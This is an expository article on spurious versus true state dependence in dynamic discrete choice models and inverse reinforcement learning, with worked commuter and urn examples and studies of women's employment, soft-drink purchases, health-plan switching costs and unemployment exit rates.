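# Spurious state dependence: how ignoring differences between people distorts dynamic choice estimates and learned rewards

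## Inferring preferences from choices made over time

Spurious state dependence is an error in the statistical study of repeated choices. People who differ in lasting, unrecorded ways tend to end up in different situations, and an analyst who overlooks these differences can wrongly attribute their effects to the situations. The error can arise wherever someone infers preferences from behaviour, as researchers in two fields do. Economists use dynamic discrete choice models to infer what workers, shoppers or patients want from their successive decisions. Machine-learning researchers use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to infer a reward function, which gives a numerical score to each action in each circumstance, from the recorded behaviour of people or agents called demonstrators.

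Both groups want to know people's preferences because a summary of past behaviour is of limited use once conditions change. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily and has seldom varied the rate. Past sales could not show how buyers would respond to a lower tax, so economists estimated buyers' preferences and simulated the response. Researchers similarly hope that a reward learned from a limited set of demonstrations can guide a robot or self-driving car in conditions the demonstrators never met.

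### A commuter and two routes

Ana drives to work every morning, either by the motorway or by a back road. An analyst records her route each working day for some months, along with the routes of several hundred of her neighbours. Records like these, which follow the same people over time, are called panel data. In economics, panel data usually cover many people for a short time each, as Aguirregabiria and Mira (2007) observe in *Dynamic Discrete Choice Structural Models*. These short records limit what an analyst can learn about any one person.

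The state is the recorded circumstances in which Ana chooses, such as this morning's weather and her previous choice, the route she took yesterday. A state may also include how long a person has already been in some situation. The action is the route Ana takes today. The transition is the rule that leads from today's state and action to tomorrow's state. Part of it is certain, because tomorrow's state will record the route she takes today as yesterday's route. The weather is random, and her driving doesn't affect it. The standard models assume that she knows the odds of each kind of weather.

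The discount factor β is the weight the traveller puts on a reward that arrives one day later. At β = 0 she is myopic and considers only today, while at β = 1 she counts every future day as heavily as today (Bierlaire, Frejinger and Hillel, 2021, *Dynamic Choice Models*).

If we leave out the weather, the state is just yesterday's route. Suppose the motorway always brings Ana a reward of 0. The back road has awkward junctions that she handles well only when they are fresh in her mind, so it brings +1 if she drove it yesterday and −1 if she did not. After a day on the motorway, a myopic Ana (β = 0) compares −1 with 0 and leans towards the motorway. A forward-looking Ana (β > 0) also counts the +1 that the back road would bring tomorrow if she drove it today.

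### The model both fields use

Two formulas turn these ingredients into predicted behaviour. The softmax choice rule gives the probability of each action:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\}}{\sum_{a'}\exp\{Q(s,a')/\sigma\}}$$

Here s is the state, a is an action, and a′ runs over every action open to Ana in that state. π(a | s) is the probability that she takes action a in state s, and these probabilities together are her policy. Q(s, a) is the total value to her of taking a in s, including future value. The positive number σ sets how random her choices are. As σ shrinks towards zero, she almost always takes the route with the higher Q, and as it grows, her choices approach a coin toss. At σ = 1, if one route's Q exceeds the other's by 1, she takes it on 73 per cent of mornings.

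The values Q come from the soft Bellman equation, here in two parts:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

$$V(s)=\sigma\log\sum_{a}\exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\}$$

r(s, a) is the immediate reward, the thing the analyst wants to recover. p(s′ | s, a) is the transition, the probability that tomorrow's state is s′ after action a in state s. V(s′) is the value of arriving in s′ with all later choices still to make. The word "soft" refers to the second line, where an ordinary Bellman equation would have the largest Q. The logarithm of summed exponentials is a smoothed maximum, which at σ = 1 and with two routes exceeds the larger Q by at most 0.69.

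V and Q depend on each other, so we solve the equation by starting from any guess for V, computing Q, using it to compute a new V, and repeating. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most β, so the process converges to a single solution whenever β is below 1.

In a constructed example with σ = 1 and β = 0, Ana takes the back road on 27 per cent of mornings that follow a motorway day and on 73 per cent of those that follow a back-road day. With the same rewards and β = 0.9, the figures rise to 60 and 92 per cent. An analyst who sees only these frequencies must therefore know or estimate β before inferring her rewards, and Rawat and Rust report that researchers often treat it as known. Even then, many different rewards fit the same choices, so the analyst needs further restrictions. The scale of the rewards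 is also arbitrary, because doubling both σ and every reward leaves each probability unchanged. Researchers in both fields therefore commonly set σ to 1, as does *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025). The same paper states that the model reduces to the ordinary logit model of a single choice when β = 0.

The two fields use different names for the same objects. The matches below draw mainly on *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

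| Object | In dynamic discrete choice | In IRL |
|---|---|---|
| r(s, a) | utility, or flow payoff | reward |
| π(a \| s) | conditional choice probability | policy |
| the formula for π | multinomial logit | softmax |
| Q(s, a) | choice-specific value | Q-function, or action value |
| V(s) | inclusive value, or Emax | soft value |

### Taste shocks or a liking for variety

Ana may take the motorway on Tuesday and the back road on Thursday even though her recorded state is the same on both days. Economists attribute the difference to something the analyst has not recorded, such as a parcel she had to drop off near the back road on Thursday. They model such influences as taste shocks, which are bonuses or penalties attached to each route each morning that Ana sees and the analyst does not. She then picks the route with the largest sum of Q and shock, so given the shocks, her choice is not random.

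The softmax rule follows if the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail to the right. When σ = 1, the probability that one route's total lies below x is exp(−e^(−(x−Q))), apart from a constant that centres the shocks on zero. The probability that all the totals lie below x is the product of these terms. Multiplying them adds the exponents, which gives another Gumbel curve with Q replaced by V(s), the logarithm of the sum of e^Q over all routes. Integrating over x gives the probability that a particular route has the highest total, which is its e^Q divided by that sum.

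The usual derivation in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), entropy regularisation, replaces random shocks with a bonus for spreading choices over several actions. The spread is measured by entropy, −Σ q log q for choice probabilities q, which is zero for someone who always takes the same road and 0.69 for someone who splits mornings evenly between two. The demonstrator maximises the average Q plus σ times the entropy. At σ = 1, the best mix makes Q(s, a) − log q(a) equal for every action, so q(a) is proportional to exp Q(s, a), which is the softmax rule again.

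On a morning after a back-road day, the back road is worth 1 to the myopic Ana and the motorway 0. If she always took the back road, she would collect 1 in reward and no entropy bonus. With the 73/27 split, she averages 0.73 in reward and 0.58 in entropy bonus, for a total of 1.31, which is V(s). The economist's Ana also averages 0.73 in recorded reward and 1.31 in total, but her other 0.58 comes from shocks, because she takes each route on the mornings when its shock is favourable.

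This agreement is general. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) proves that the same reward and discount factor yield the same Q and policy under either account. This requires shocks with mean zero and unit scale, and an entropy weight of 1. Kang concludes that the two accounts could not be distinguished from any record of states and actions, however long.

It is less clear what the entropy term represents in a real person. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use it to treat poor choices as random mistakes, so that the model never assigns zero probability to something a demonstrator did. They also present maximum entropy as a rule that the analyst should choose, from all the policies that fit the data, the one that assumes least beyond the data. On that view, Ana need not care about variety. Rawat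 and Rust doubt that people have any reason to care about the entropy of their own choices. They mention a theory in which entropy measures the cost of gathering information, but it covers only a single choice. The economists' interpretation seems more natural for human commuters, since it assumes only that people know things about their mornings that the analyst does not.

### One reward for everyone

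Nothing in the formulas so far says whose reward r is. The basic version of the model fits one reward to the whole panel, and the usual objective is the likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to all the recorded choices:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{t}\pi_\theta(a_{it}\mid s_{it})$$

The index i runs over the N people and t over the days, and θ is the list of numbers that determines the reward. θ has no index i, so Ana and all her neighbours have the same tastes by assumption. Fitting one set of parameters to everyone's data in this way gives a pooled estimate. The common IRL method also produces one reward for everyone. It counts the features of the demonstrated behaviour, such as the number of mornings on which people took the back road, averages the counts over all demonstrators, and adjusts the reward until the model reproduces the average.

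Multiplying Monday's probability by Tuesday's requires a second assumption, that the hidden shocks are independent over time. Once the analyst knows the state, Monday's unrecorded reasons must carry no information about Tuesday's. That may well be true of parcels, but a dislike of motorways persists from day to day.

Researchers know these are strong assumptions. Rawat and Rust call the assumption of independent shocks restrictive and say it is made to keep computation manageable, and Aguirregabiria and Mira list permanent unobserved differences between people among the departures from the basic model. Many applied studies in economics allow for such differences, usually by assuming a small number of groups with different tastes. In IRL, the assumption that people have no such differences is easier to miss. Kang opens with workers choosing between job offers, customers redeeming coupons and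 physicians choosing treatments, which all involve many decision makers, but then defines the formal problem using data from a single expert policy. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) objects directly that real data typically come from a mixed population. Some methods learn several reward functions, and *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) covers a number of them, but they are additions to the standard model.

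A type is a lasting difference between people in tastes or abilities that the analyst does not observe. One of Ana's neighbours hates lorries; another grew up on narrow lanes and finds the junctions easy. In the economists' version of the model a type has an obvious place, and Bierlaire and colleagues write the utility in essentially this way:

$$u_{it}(a)=r(s_{it},a)+\alpha_i(a)+\varepsilon_{it}(a)$$

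u is what person i gets from action a on day t. The shock ε is new every morning, while α, which has no t, stays with the person. An analyst who leaves α out pushes it into the shock. Monday's hidden part and Tuesday's then both contain the same α, and the independence that the likelihood relies on is gone. Recording more about each driver (age, car, years in the district) helps only as far as the records capture the difference in taste. People can also differ in their patience, and Bierlaire and colleagues accordingly allow each individual a separate discount factor.

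The model in *Conditional Choice Probability Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models With Unobserved Heterogeneity* (Arcidiacono and Miller, 2011) allows unobserved differences to stay fixed or change randomly over time. The word "type" refers only to differences that last.

Suppose familiarity has no effect on any of the commuters' choices, but some have always preferred the back road and others the motorway. Yesterday's route is then evidence of a driver's taste, and pooling the drivers produces an estimated familiarity reward like Ana's. This error is called spurious state dependence. An analyst who trusted the estimate would predict that closing the motorway for one day would make drivers more likely to take the back road afterwards, when each would actually choose the next morning as if the closure had never happened.

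## True and spurious state dependence

The example of the one-day motorway closure compares a driver's choices after an event with the choices she would have made without it. The definitions of true and spurious state dependence use the same comparison. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, noted that people who have experienced an event, such as an accident, unemployment or paid work, are more likely to experience it in the future than people who have not. He gave two explanations for this pattern.

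True state dependence exists when an experience changes the preferences, prices or constraints that affect a person's later choices. Heckman's test is whether "an otherwise identical individual who did not experience the event would behave differently". Suppose two copies of Ana are identical until Monday, when a closure forces one of them onto the back road. If their chances of taking it on Tuesday differ, Monday's drive caused the difference.

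When familiarity has no effect on the commuters' route choices, the link between their successive routes is spurious state dependence. Heckman attributes it to lasting, unmeasured differences between people that affect their chance of experiencing an event but are not changed by it.

True state dependence can arise without habit. For example, work experience can raise a worker's wage, and someone who has paid the costs of entering a job does not pay them again while she keeps it. Heckman also includes a shopper who plans all her purchases in advance, because buying something today leaves her less money for tomorrow. Evidence of true state dependence therefore does not show that people are short-sighted.

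Whether state dependence is true or spurious matters for policy. Heckman contrasts two views of unemployment from the 1970s. Phelps argued that short-term measures against unemployment also lower it in the long run, because they stop people from losing valuable work experience. Cripps and Tarling assumed instead that some people are simply more prone to unemployment than others, and that being unemployed does not affect anyone's later chances, so in their model the same measures have no long-term effect.

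### Four urns

Statisticians had met the problem earlier, when studying accidents. A worker who has had one accident is more likely to have another, either because the first accident changed him or because he was accident-prone from the start. Heckman credits the founding work to Feller in 1943 and to Bates and Neyman in 1951. Other researchers had tried and failed to choose between the explanations by counting each person's accidents. Bates and Neyman showed that telling them apart requires the history of each person's accidents over time.

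Heckman used urns to illustrate the possibilities. Each person owns an urn of red and black balls and draws one ball each period. A red ball means the event happens, for instance that a woman works that year.

With identical urns, the simplest scheme, everyone has the same mix of balls and puts each ball back after drawing it. With different urns, people also put the ball back, but some have mostly red balls and others mostly black. With reinforced urns, everyone starts with the same mix, and each red draw adds more red balls to that person's urn. In one variant, the added balls stay only until the next black draw, like skills that are useful only in the current job. With drifting urns, everyone again starts with the same mix, but after each draw some randomly chosen balls are replaced with others from a large common store, regardless of the colour drawn.

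| Scheme | Pattern in the records | State dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Identical urns | Past draws are no help in predicting later ones | None |
| Different urns | Past draws predict later ones across people, but no individual's chance ever changes | Spurious |
| Reinforced urns | An individual's chance changes as a result of her own draws | True |
| Drifting urns | Past draws predict later ones, less well the longer ago they happened | Spurious |

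Different urns and reinforced urns both produce the pattern Heckman began with. To tell them apart, he proposed looking at one woman's record at a time. If her chance of working stays the same at different stages of her life, whatever she did before, she has no true state dependence. Heckman notes that this test assumes that urns don't drift, since drift would also change a woman's chance of working over her life.

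### Sorting that looks like habit

In a simple example, half the people in a population choose A with probability 0.8 in every period, and the other half choose A with probability 0.2. Past choices don't affect later ones, so any apparent state dependence comes from differences between people.

The first group chose A four times as often as the second, so it makes up 80 per cent of the people who chose A last time and 20 per cent of those who did not.

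| | Chose A last time | Did not choose A last time |
|---|---|---|
| Share who belong to the 0.8 group | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of A now, 0.8 group | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of A now, 0.2 group | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of A now, everyone | 68% | 32% |

The bottom row is a weighted average of the two groups' chances of choosing A. The average is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 after A and 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 after the other choice. The population as a whole therefore seems to have a strong habit, even though neither group's chance of choosing A depends on its last choice.

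An analyst who fits one logit model to everybody includes last period's choice as an explanatory variable. Its coefficient is the gap between the log odds of A after A and after not-A:

$$\log\frac{0.68}{0.32}-\log\frac{0.32}{0.68}=0.754-(-0.754)\approx 1.51$$

Within either group the gap is zero. The estimate converges to 1.51 as more people are added, so sampling error doesn't explain it. A value of 1.51 would mean that choosing A once multiplies the odds of choosing it again by 4.5.

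Suppose a policy now makes everyone choose A once. The pooled model predicts that 68 per cent will choose A the next time, when in fact 50 per cent will. Without the policy, the model underestimates how many people choose A four times running. It predicts 16 per cent (0.5 × 0.68³), but the true figure is 21 per cent, the average of 0.8⁴ and 0.2⁴. People in the 0.8 group are far more likely to return to A after a lapse than a model with a single set of tastes predicts.

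### Why the pooled coefficient is too high

Heckman explained the error with a regression equation for a woman's work:

$$d(i,t)=\phi(i)+\delta\sum_{t'<t}d(i,t')+U(i,t)$$

Here d(i, t) is 1 if woman i works in year t and 0 otherwise. The sum counts the earlier years in which she worked, and δ is the true effect of one more such year. U(i, t) is the chance variation in year t, and the constant φ(i) is her underlying tendency to work.

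A pooled regression replaces every φ(i) with the population average, so each woman's difference from that average ends up in the error term, as α did in the commuters' model. Regression gives the right δ only if the error is unrelated to the number of years worked. Women with a high φ(i) have worked in more of the earlier years, so the two are related and the estimate of δ comes out too high.

In the example above, the bias is the slope from regressing the second choice on the first. Since δ is zero, the two choices vary together only because both depend on the person's group, so their covariance is the variance of the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, which is 0.09. Dividing this by the variance of the first choice, 0.25, gives a slope of 0.36, which equals the gap between 68 and 32 per cent.

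The bias spreads to other variables as well. Suppose that children reduce a woman's chance of working, with a true effect β below zero, and that the number of children is unrelated to φ(i). In a large sample the pooled estimates approach

$$\hat\beta\to\beta-\frac{m_{ch}\,m_{h\varepsilon}}{D},\qquad \hat\delta\to\delta+\frac{m_{cc}\,m_{h\varepsilon}}{D},\qquad D=m_{cc}m_{hh}-m_{ch}^2$$

Here m_cc and m_hh are the variances of the number of children and the work history, and m_ch is their covariance. The covariance between the work history and the error, m_hε, is positive for the reason just given, and D is always positive. Women with more children have usually worked less, so m_ch is negative, which pushes the estimate of β up towards zero. The pooled regression therefore overstates the effect of past work and understates the effect of children.

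With invented values of 1 for both variances, −0.5 for m_ch and 0.3 for m_hε, D is 0.75. The estimated effect of past work is then too high by 0.4, and a true effect of children of −0.5 is estimated as −0.3. If children were unrelated to work history, their estimated effect would be correct.

### Married women's work

Heckman tested the argument on the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a survey that follows American families from year to year. He studied 198 white women aged 45 to 59 in 1968 and 332 aged 30 to 44, each married to the same man throughout. He counted a woman as working in any year in which she did any paid work.

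Between 1968 and 1970, 87 of the 198 older women never worked and 78 worked every year. The urn schemes illustrate several possible reasons why so few women switched, and Heckman's model allowed for these together. In this probit model, which resembles the logit but uses normally distributed shocks, a woman's chance of working depended on her education, family income, children, local and national unemployment, and the number of recent years she had worked. Unmeasured influences on each woman could also persist from year to year.

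In the most general version of the model, the coefficient on recent work experience for the older women was 0.136. It rose to 1.46 when Heckman assumed that unmeasured influences were independent from year to year, as a model without heterogeneity requires. For a woman who would otherwise have an even chance of working, one more year of past work would raise that chance to 93 per cent under the higher estimate and 55 per cent under the lower one.

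Heckman himself highlighted the tenfold gap, but the lower estimate is not very precise. His final preferred version, in which the unmeasured influences drift over time, gave 0.273, which makes the overstatement about fivefold. Neither estimate differs significantly from zero by the usual test on a single coefficient. Heckman instead compared how well the model fits with and without recent experience. This comparison favoured a real effect, though he called the evidence weak unless the spread of the unmeasured influences stays constant over time.

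Among the younger women, past work may have no effect at all. Ignoring heterogeneity gave a coefficient of 1.14, while allowing for it gave 0.116, with a standard error of about the same size. Leaving out recent experience hardly worsened the fit. A less restricted version gave a larger effect, but Heckman distrusted that estimate because the computation was unstable. He suggested that women raising young children gain fewer lasting skills from a year of work than older women who are returning to employment in earnest.

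He also tentatively broke true state dependence into its sources. In a wider sample of 672 women, he attributed 49 per cent of the effect of past work to higher wages, which made working more attractive. The rest came from other sources, such as the costs of entering work or changes in taste. The calculation assumes that local unemployment affects work only through wages, which Heckman conceded was easy to challenge.

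Heckman estimated the models on the first three years, so comparing their forecasts with the next three gives a separate check. The forecasts below are for the 198 older women in 1971–73.

| | Never worked | Worked every year |
|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 96 | 76 |
| Forecast with past work included, heterogeneity ignored | 145 | 2 |
| Forecast with both ignored | 36 | 37 |

The model that used past work as a stand-in for heterogeneity forecast worse than the model that included neither. Its pooled coefficient of 1.46 applies to the number of years worked in the sample. The coefficient describes the women between 1968 and 1970, but its predictions for later years were wrong for almost all of the steady workers.

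### Soft drinks, groceries and health plans

Marketing researchers have long argued over how much of brand loyalty is habit, and the same question arises with repeat employment. Dano, Honoré and Weidner (2026), in *Dynamic Panel Multinomial Logit Models*, studied 47,933 soft drink purchases that 8,100 American households made in 2019, grouping the drinks into five categories. Households bought the same category as on their previous purchase 59 per cent of the time, and the figure for cola was 66 per cent.

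The first model was a logit with price, the previous category and a few household characteristics such as income and size. The second model allowed each household its own unrestricted preference for each category, and was estimated with a method in which these preferences cancel out of the estimating equations. The coefficients below, from the same purchases, measure how much more attractive a category becomes right after the household buys it.

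| | Unobserved tastes ignored | Household tastes allowed for |
|---|---|---|
| Cola | 1.52 | 0.14 |
| Root beer and ginger | 1.61 | 0.16 |
| Citrus | 1.54 | 0.02 |
| Unique flavour | 2.52 | 0.29 |
| Other | 1.64 | 0.08 |
| Price | −0.115 | −0.110 |

Buying cola multiplies the odds of buying it again by about 4.6 in the left-hand column and by 1.15 in the right. Three of the five coefficients on the right are still more than twice their standard errors, so some habit probably remains. The coefficients for citrus drinks and the "other" category are indistinguishable from zero.

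The price coefficient hardly changes, which fits Heckman's formula. Dano and colleagues measured the average price in a household's area during the week of purchase, which has little to do with that household's fixed tastes or previous purchase. In the earlier regression, the coefficient on children was distorted because the number of children was correlated with work history. Prices here have no such link, so an analyst interested only in price sensitivity could have used the pooled model with little harm.

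Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010), in *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, found that shoppers' tendency to repeat a brand of packaged goods persisted after flexible controls for differences in taste, and that drifting tastes did not explain it. They concluded that the state dependence was real and then examined possible causes, including loyalty formed by past purchases and the cost of searching for alternatives.

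The two results could both be right, because a household can be loyal to a brand of cola without becoming any more inclined to buy cola than citrus drinks. The studies also handle tastes differently. Dubé and colleagues estimated how tastes vary across the population, while Dano and colleagues placed no restriction on how each household's tastes relate to its earlier purchases.

The first purchase in any dataset already reflects the household's tastes and its purchases before the records began, so an analyst cannot treat it as random. Simonov, Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2020) found in *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction* that popular simple fixes for this problem of initial conditions could leave the estimate of state dependence wrong by a factor of 2 to 2.5, even in fairly long panels. Their own correction assumes that prices and choices have settled into a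 stable pattern, which seems reasonable for long-established grocery products.

Evidence from health insurance falls in between. In *Unobserved Heterogeneity, State Dependence, and Health Plan Choices* (2021), Pakes, Porter and colleagues studied a Massachusetts programme in which people on low incomes chose among subsidised private plans. They expressed state dependence as a switching cost, the dollar amount a person would pay to avoid changing plans.

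Their method uses price changes to bound the switching cost while allowing each person any fixed liking for each plan. Suppose a group has held one plan for two years. The plan's price rises and some of them leave. The price then falls below its original level, yet fewer of the group choose the plan than before the rise. Their tastes are the same and the plan is cheaper, so a cost of switching back must be keeping some of them away, and the size of the price cut gives a minimum for it. The switches people did make give a maximum, because a high enough cost would have prevented some of them.

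Pakes and colleagues estimated the switching cost at $102 to $186 a year. Models that left out individual preferences for particular plans gave estimates of $989 to $1,527, even with up to 252 combinations of personal and plan characteristics. For comparison, average premiums were $575 to $740 a year. People therefore face a real cost of switching, but it is much smaller than earlier methods had implied.

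The same study's estimate rose to $591 under a particular assumed distribution for the shocks. The statistical range around that figure, $432 to $754, barely overlaps with the range around the bounds, $78 to $450. Both ranges lie well below the estimates that ignore individual preferences, so the direction of the bias is clearer than the exact cost.

The difference would matter to an insurer setting prices. The largest plan raised its average annual premium from $701 to $1,171 and, after losing many customers, cut it to $554 in 2013. Pakes and colleagues simulated what would have happened if the plan had charged the average of its 2012 and 2013 prices in both years. Using their lower estimate of the switching cost, they predicted a fall in the plan's 2012 market share four to five times larger than with the higher estimate. The predicted change over the two years also had the opposite sign.

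### Tastes that drift

All these comparisons treat unobserved tastes as fixed, but tastes can change for reasons unrelated to a person's choices, as in the drifting urns. A shopper may lose her taste for sugary drinks for half a year after reading about diabetes. Her purchases in June then help predict her purchases in July, although buying a drink in June has no effect on what she buys in July.

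This counts as spurious state dependence under Heckman's definition, which requires only that the unmeasured influences persist for some time and that choices do not affect them. A type is the special case in which the influence never changes.

Giving each person a separate constant accounts for fixed differences between people, but not for drift in one person's preferences. Suppose a person's probability of choosing A is either 0.8 or 0.2, with a 10 per cent chance of switching between the two each period, whatever she chooses. In a long record of her choices, A follows A 64 per cent of the time and follows not-A 36 per cent of the time. A logit model fitted to her record alone would give a lagged-choice coefficient of about 1.19, though the true coefficient is again 0. The association weakens as the gap between choices grows, so two periods after an A, the chance of another is about 62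 per cent.

Heckman looked for this fading in his data. If the unmeasured influences on women's work were permanent, they would be as closely correlated two years apart as one year apart. He found correlations of about 0.92 for one year and 0.85 for two. Since 0.92 squared is about 0.85, this is the pattern one would expect if each year's influence were a fraction of the previous year's plus something new. He concluded that the usual division into a permanent part and a purely momentary part was a poor description of women's tastes.

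Dano and colleagues assume that the shocks are independent across purchases. If soft drink tastes drifted during 2019, their method would tend to attribute some of the drift to habit, so the small coefficients in the right-hand column above might still be too large.

### Misrecorded choices

The later dispute over women's employment shows how much the answer depends on which sources of persistence a model includes. Hyslop (1999) studied 1,812 married American women over seven years from 1979, again using the Panel Study of Income Dynamics. Keane and Sauer (2007), in *Implications of Classification Error for the Dynamics of Female Labor Supply*, reproduced his results and then changed one assumption.

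When Hyslop's model allowed only for permanent differences between women, those differences accounted for 80 per cent of the variation that the recorded variables left unexplained. When he also let the unmeasured influences drift over time, the share fell to 55 per cent. Letting last year's work affect this year's reduced it further to 49 per cent. Working last year had a large coefficient of 1.04, and the estimated drift went from strongly positive to slightly negative. All three explanations can account for some of the same persistence in the data, so adding one changes how much is attributed to the others.

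Keane and Sauer then allowed for the possibility that the survey had recorded some women's work status wrongly. Other researchers had compared interviews with repeat interviews in a different American survey and found that about 1.5 per cent of employed people were recorded as not employed, and about 4 per cent of unemployed people were recorded as employed.

Such errors matter even when they are rare, because one wrong entry creates two changes that never happened. A woman who worked in all seven years but has one year recorded wrongly appears to have left work and returned. If errors are independent and affect 1.5 per cent of entries each year, about one seven-year record in ten would contain a mistake. A model that does not allow for these errors overestimates how often women with such records move in and out of work, so it attributes too little of their behaviour to permanent differences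 between people.

Allowing for errors raised the share due to permanent differences from 49 to 78 per cent. The coefficient on working last year fell from 1.04 to about 0.73, and the drift became strongly positive again. The model fitted the data much better and implied an overall error rate of only 1.8 per cent. Keane and Sauer also found that mistakes tended to repeat. In one version, a woman who was not working was recorded as employed 6 per cent of the time if the previous year's record showed her not working, and 25 per cent of the time if it showed her working.

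The correction overturned one of Hyslop's main conclusions, that the number of children could be treated as unrelated to women's unobserved tastes. He had found no evidence that women with a stronger lasting inclination to work had fewer children, but once errors were allowed for, the data strongly rejected his conclusion. *Classification error in dynamic discrete choice models* (2009), the published version of the paper, kept this result. Some true state dependence remained in every version, and the estimate of 0.73 is still a substantial effect of working last year.

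### Habits that create types

Heckman assumed that events leave the unmeasured differences between people unchanged. He called this assumption crucial and pointed out that he could not test it. Women may spend more time acquiring skills in years when they work, and no survey records that time. The skills would then appear in his estimates as an unmeasured difference between women, even though past work produced them. When this happens, controlling for heterogeneity also removes some true state dependence, so an estimate such as 0.136 is too low.

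State dependence and fixed differences between people can produce the same pattern of choices, as an urn example shows. Suppose everyone starts with an urn containing one red ball and one black ball, and each ball drawn is returned with another of the same colour. The chance that the first two draws are both red is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and the chance of red then black is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. Now suppose people have different urns that never change, with the share of red balls spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the population. The chance of two reds is the average of the squared share, which is also 1/3, and the chance of red then black is again 1/6.

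The match holds for sequences of any length. Heckman notes that analysts cannot distinguish the two schemes with any panel data in this special case, where each draw adds the same number of balls whichever colour comes up. They can do so if red and black draws add different numbers of balls and nothing else changes the urns over time.

The match arises because each draw changes an urn's mix less as the urn fills up. After 1,000 draws it holds 1,002 balls, and one more changes the share of red by less than a tenth of a percentage point. By then, each person's early draws have nearly fixed their mix. An analyst who starts recording at that point sees people with different, stable tastes that their own past choices created.

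Whether an otherwise identical person would behave differently now depends on how much of her past we change. Removing her latest draw would change her behaviour almost not at all, but replacing her first hundred draws might change it a lot. The same is true of the neighbour who grew up on narrow lanes. Over a few months of commuting, his ease at the junctions is a fixed type, and closing the motorway for a day would not change it, but he might never have acquired it if he had grown up beside the motorway.

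Health insurance may work the same way. Pakes and colleagues suggest that strong preferences for particular plans come partly from patients' existing relationships with doctors and hospitals, which differ from plan to plan. Some of those relationships may have begun only because the patient once joined the plan. A regulator can treat these preferences as fixed when reminding people to compare plans this year, but choosing a default plan for new members may create such preferences.

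## Exit rates that fall although no individual changes

The state can include how long a person has been in a situation, and analysts can misread this duration just as they can misread yesterday's route or last year's job. Workers who have been unemployed for a year find jobs at a lower rate than workers who lost theirs last month. Long unemployment may have eroded their skills or put employers off. Or each worker's chances may have stayed the same, while the people who find work easily left unemployment early.

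### Exit rates and survivor functions

Suppose 2,000 people lose their jobs on the same day, and 600 of them find work in the first month and another 340 in the second. The exit rate is the chance of leaving a situation now, given that one has not left yet. It is 600 out of 2,000, or 30 per cent, in the first month and 340 out of the remaining 1,400, or about 24 per cent, in the second. The survivor function S(t) is the share of spells that last longer than t, which here is 0.70 after one month and 0.53 after two.

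When time runs continuously, the two are linked by

$$h(t)=\frac{g(t)}{S(t)},\qquad S(t)=\exp\Big\{-\int_0^t h(u)\,du\Big\}$$

Here h(t) is the exit rate and g(t) is the density of spell lengths, so g(t) times a short interval gives the share of spells that end in that interval. Heckman (2023) points out in *Multistate Duration Models* that h and S can each be calculated from the other. Someone with a constant exit rate of 0.1 a month has probability S(t) = e^(−0.1t) of staying longer than t months, and stays for ten months on average.

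Duration dependence is a change in the exit rate as a spell grows longer, negative if the rate falls and positive if it rises. It is a form of true state dependence if the time an individual has spent in a situation changes her own chance of leaving.

In theory, an unemployed worker's exit rate can rise or fall the longer she is unemployed. In the standard search model, she accepts the first job offer that pays at least the lowest wage she is willing to take, so her exit rate is the rate at which offers arrive times the chance that an offer meets that wage. If offers arrive at a rate of 0.5 a month and she would accept one in five, her exit rate is 0.1 a month. If her savings run down and she becomes willing to accept two in five, it rises to 0.2. If instead employers grow wary of her and offers arrive half as often, it falls to 0.05.

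### Fast and slow leavers

The figures of 600 and 340 come from a constructed population of 2,000 job seekers. Half have a 0.5 chance of finding work each month and half have a 0.1 chance, however long they have been looking.

| Month | Fast leavers still unemployed | Slow leavers still unemployed | Share who are fast | Find work this month | Exit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 600 | 0.300 |
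| 2 | 500 | 900 | 36% | 340 | 0.243 |
| 3 | 250 | 810 | 24% | 206 | 0.194 |
| 4 | 125 | 729 | 15% | 135 | 0.159 |

The exit rate falls by almost half in three months and keeps falling towards 0.1, the rate of the slow leavers, because eventually almost everyone who remains is a slow leaver.

Giving a short temporary job to everyone who reaches the third month would not raise their exit rate. When the jobs ended, it would still be 0.194, because the mix of fast and slow leavers would be the same. An analyst who thought that being unemployed had caused the decline might recommend such a programme, expecting the rate to return to 0.300, the rate for new job losers.

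### The variance identity

The link between the population's exit rate and the rates of individuals can be worked out exactly. Let h_k(t) be the exit rate of type k, and let w_k(t) be that type's share of the people still in the spell at time t. The population's exit rate is the weighted average

$$H(t)=\sum_k w_k(t)\,h_k(t)$$

Members of type k leave at the rate h_k, while the remaining group as a whole shrinks at the rate H. The type's share therefore changes at a proportional rate equal to the difference:

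$$\frac{dw_k}{dt}=w_k\,(H-h_k)$$

A type that leaves faster than average loses share. H can change because the individual rates change or because the shares do, and the product rule separates the two:

$$\frac{dH}{dt}=\sum_k w_k\frac{dh_k}{dt}+\sum_k h_k\,w_k\,(H-h_k)$$

The second sum equals H² minus the average of the squared rates. The average of the squares minus the square of the average is the variance, so

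$$\frac{dH}{dt}=\underbrace{\sum_k w_k\frac{dh_k}{dt}}_{\text{average individual slope}}-\underbrace{\sum_k w_k\,(h_k-H)^2}_{\text{variance of individual rates}}$$

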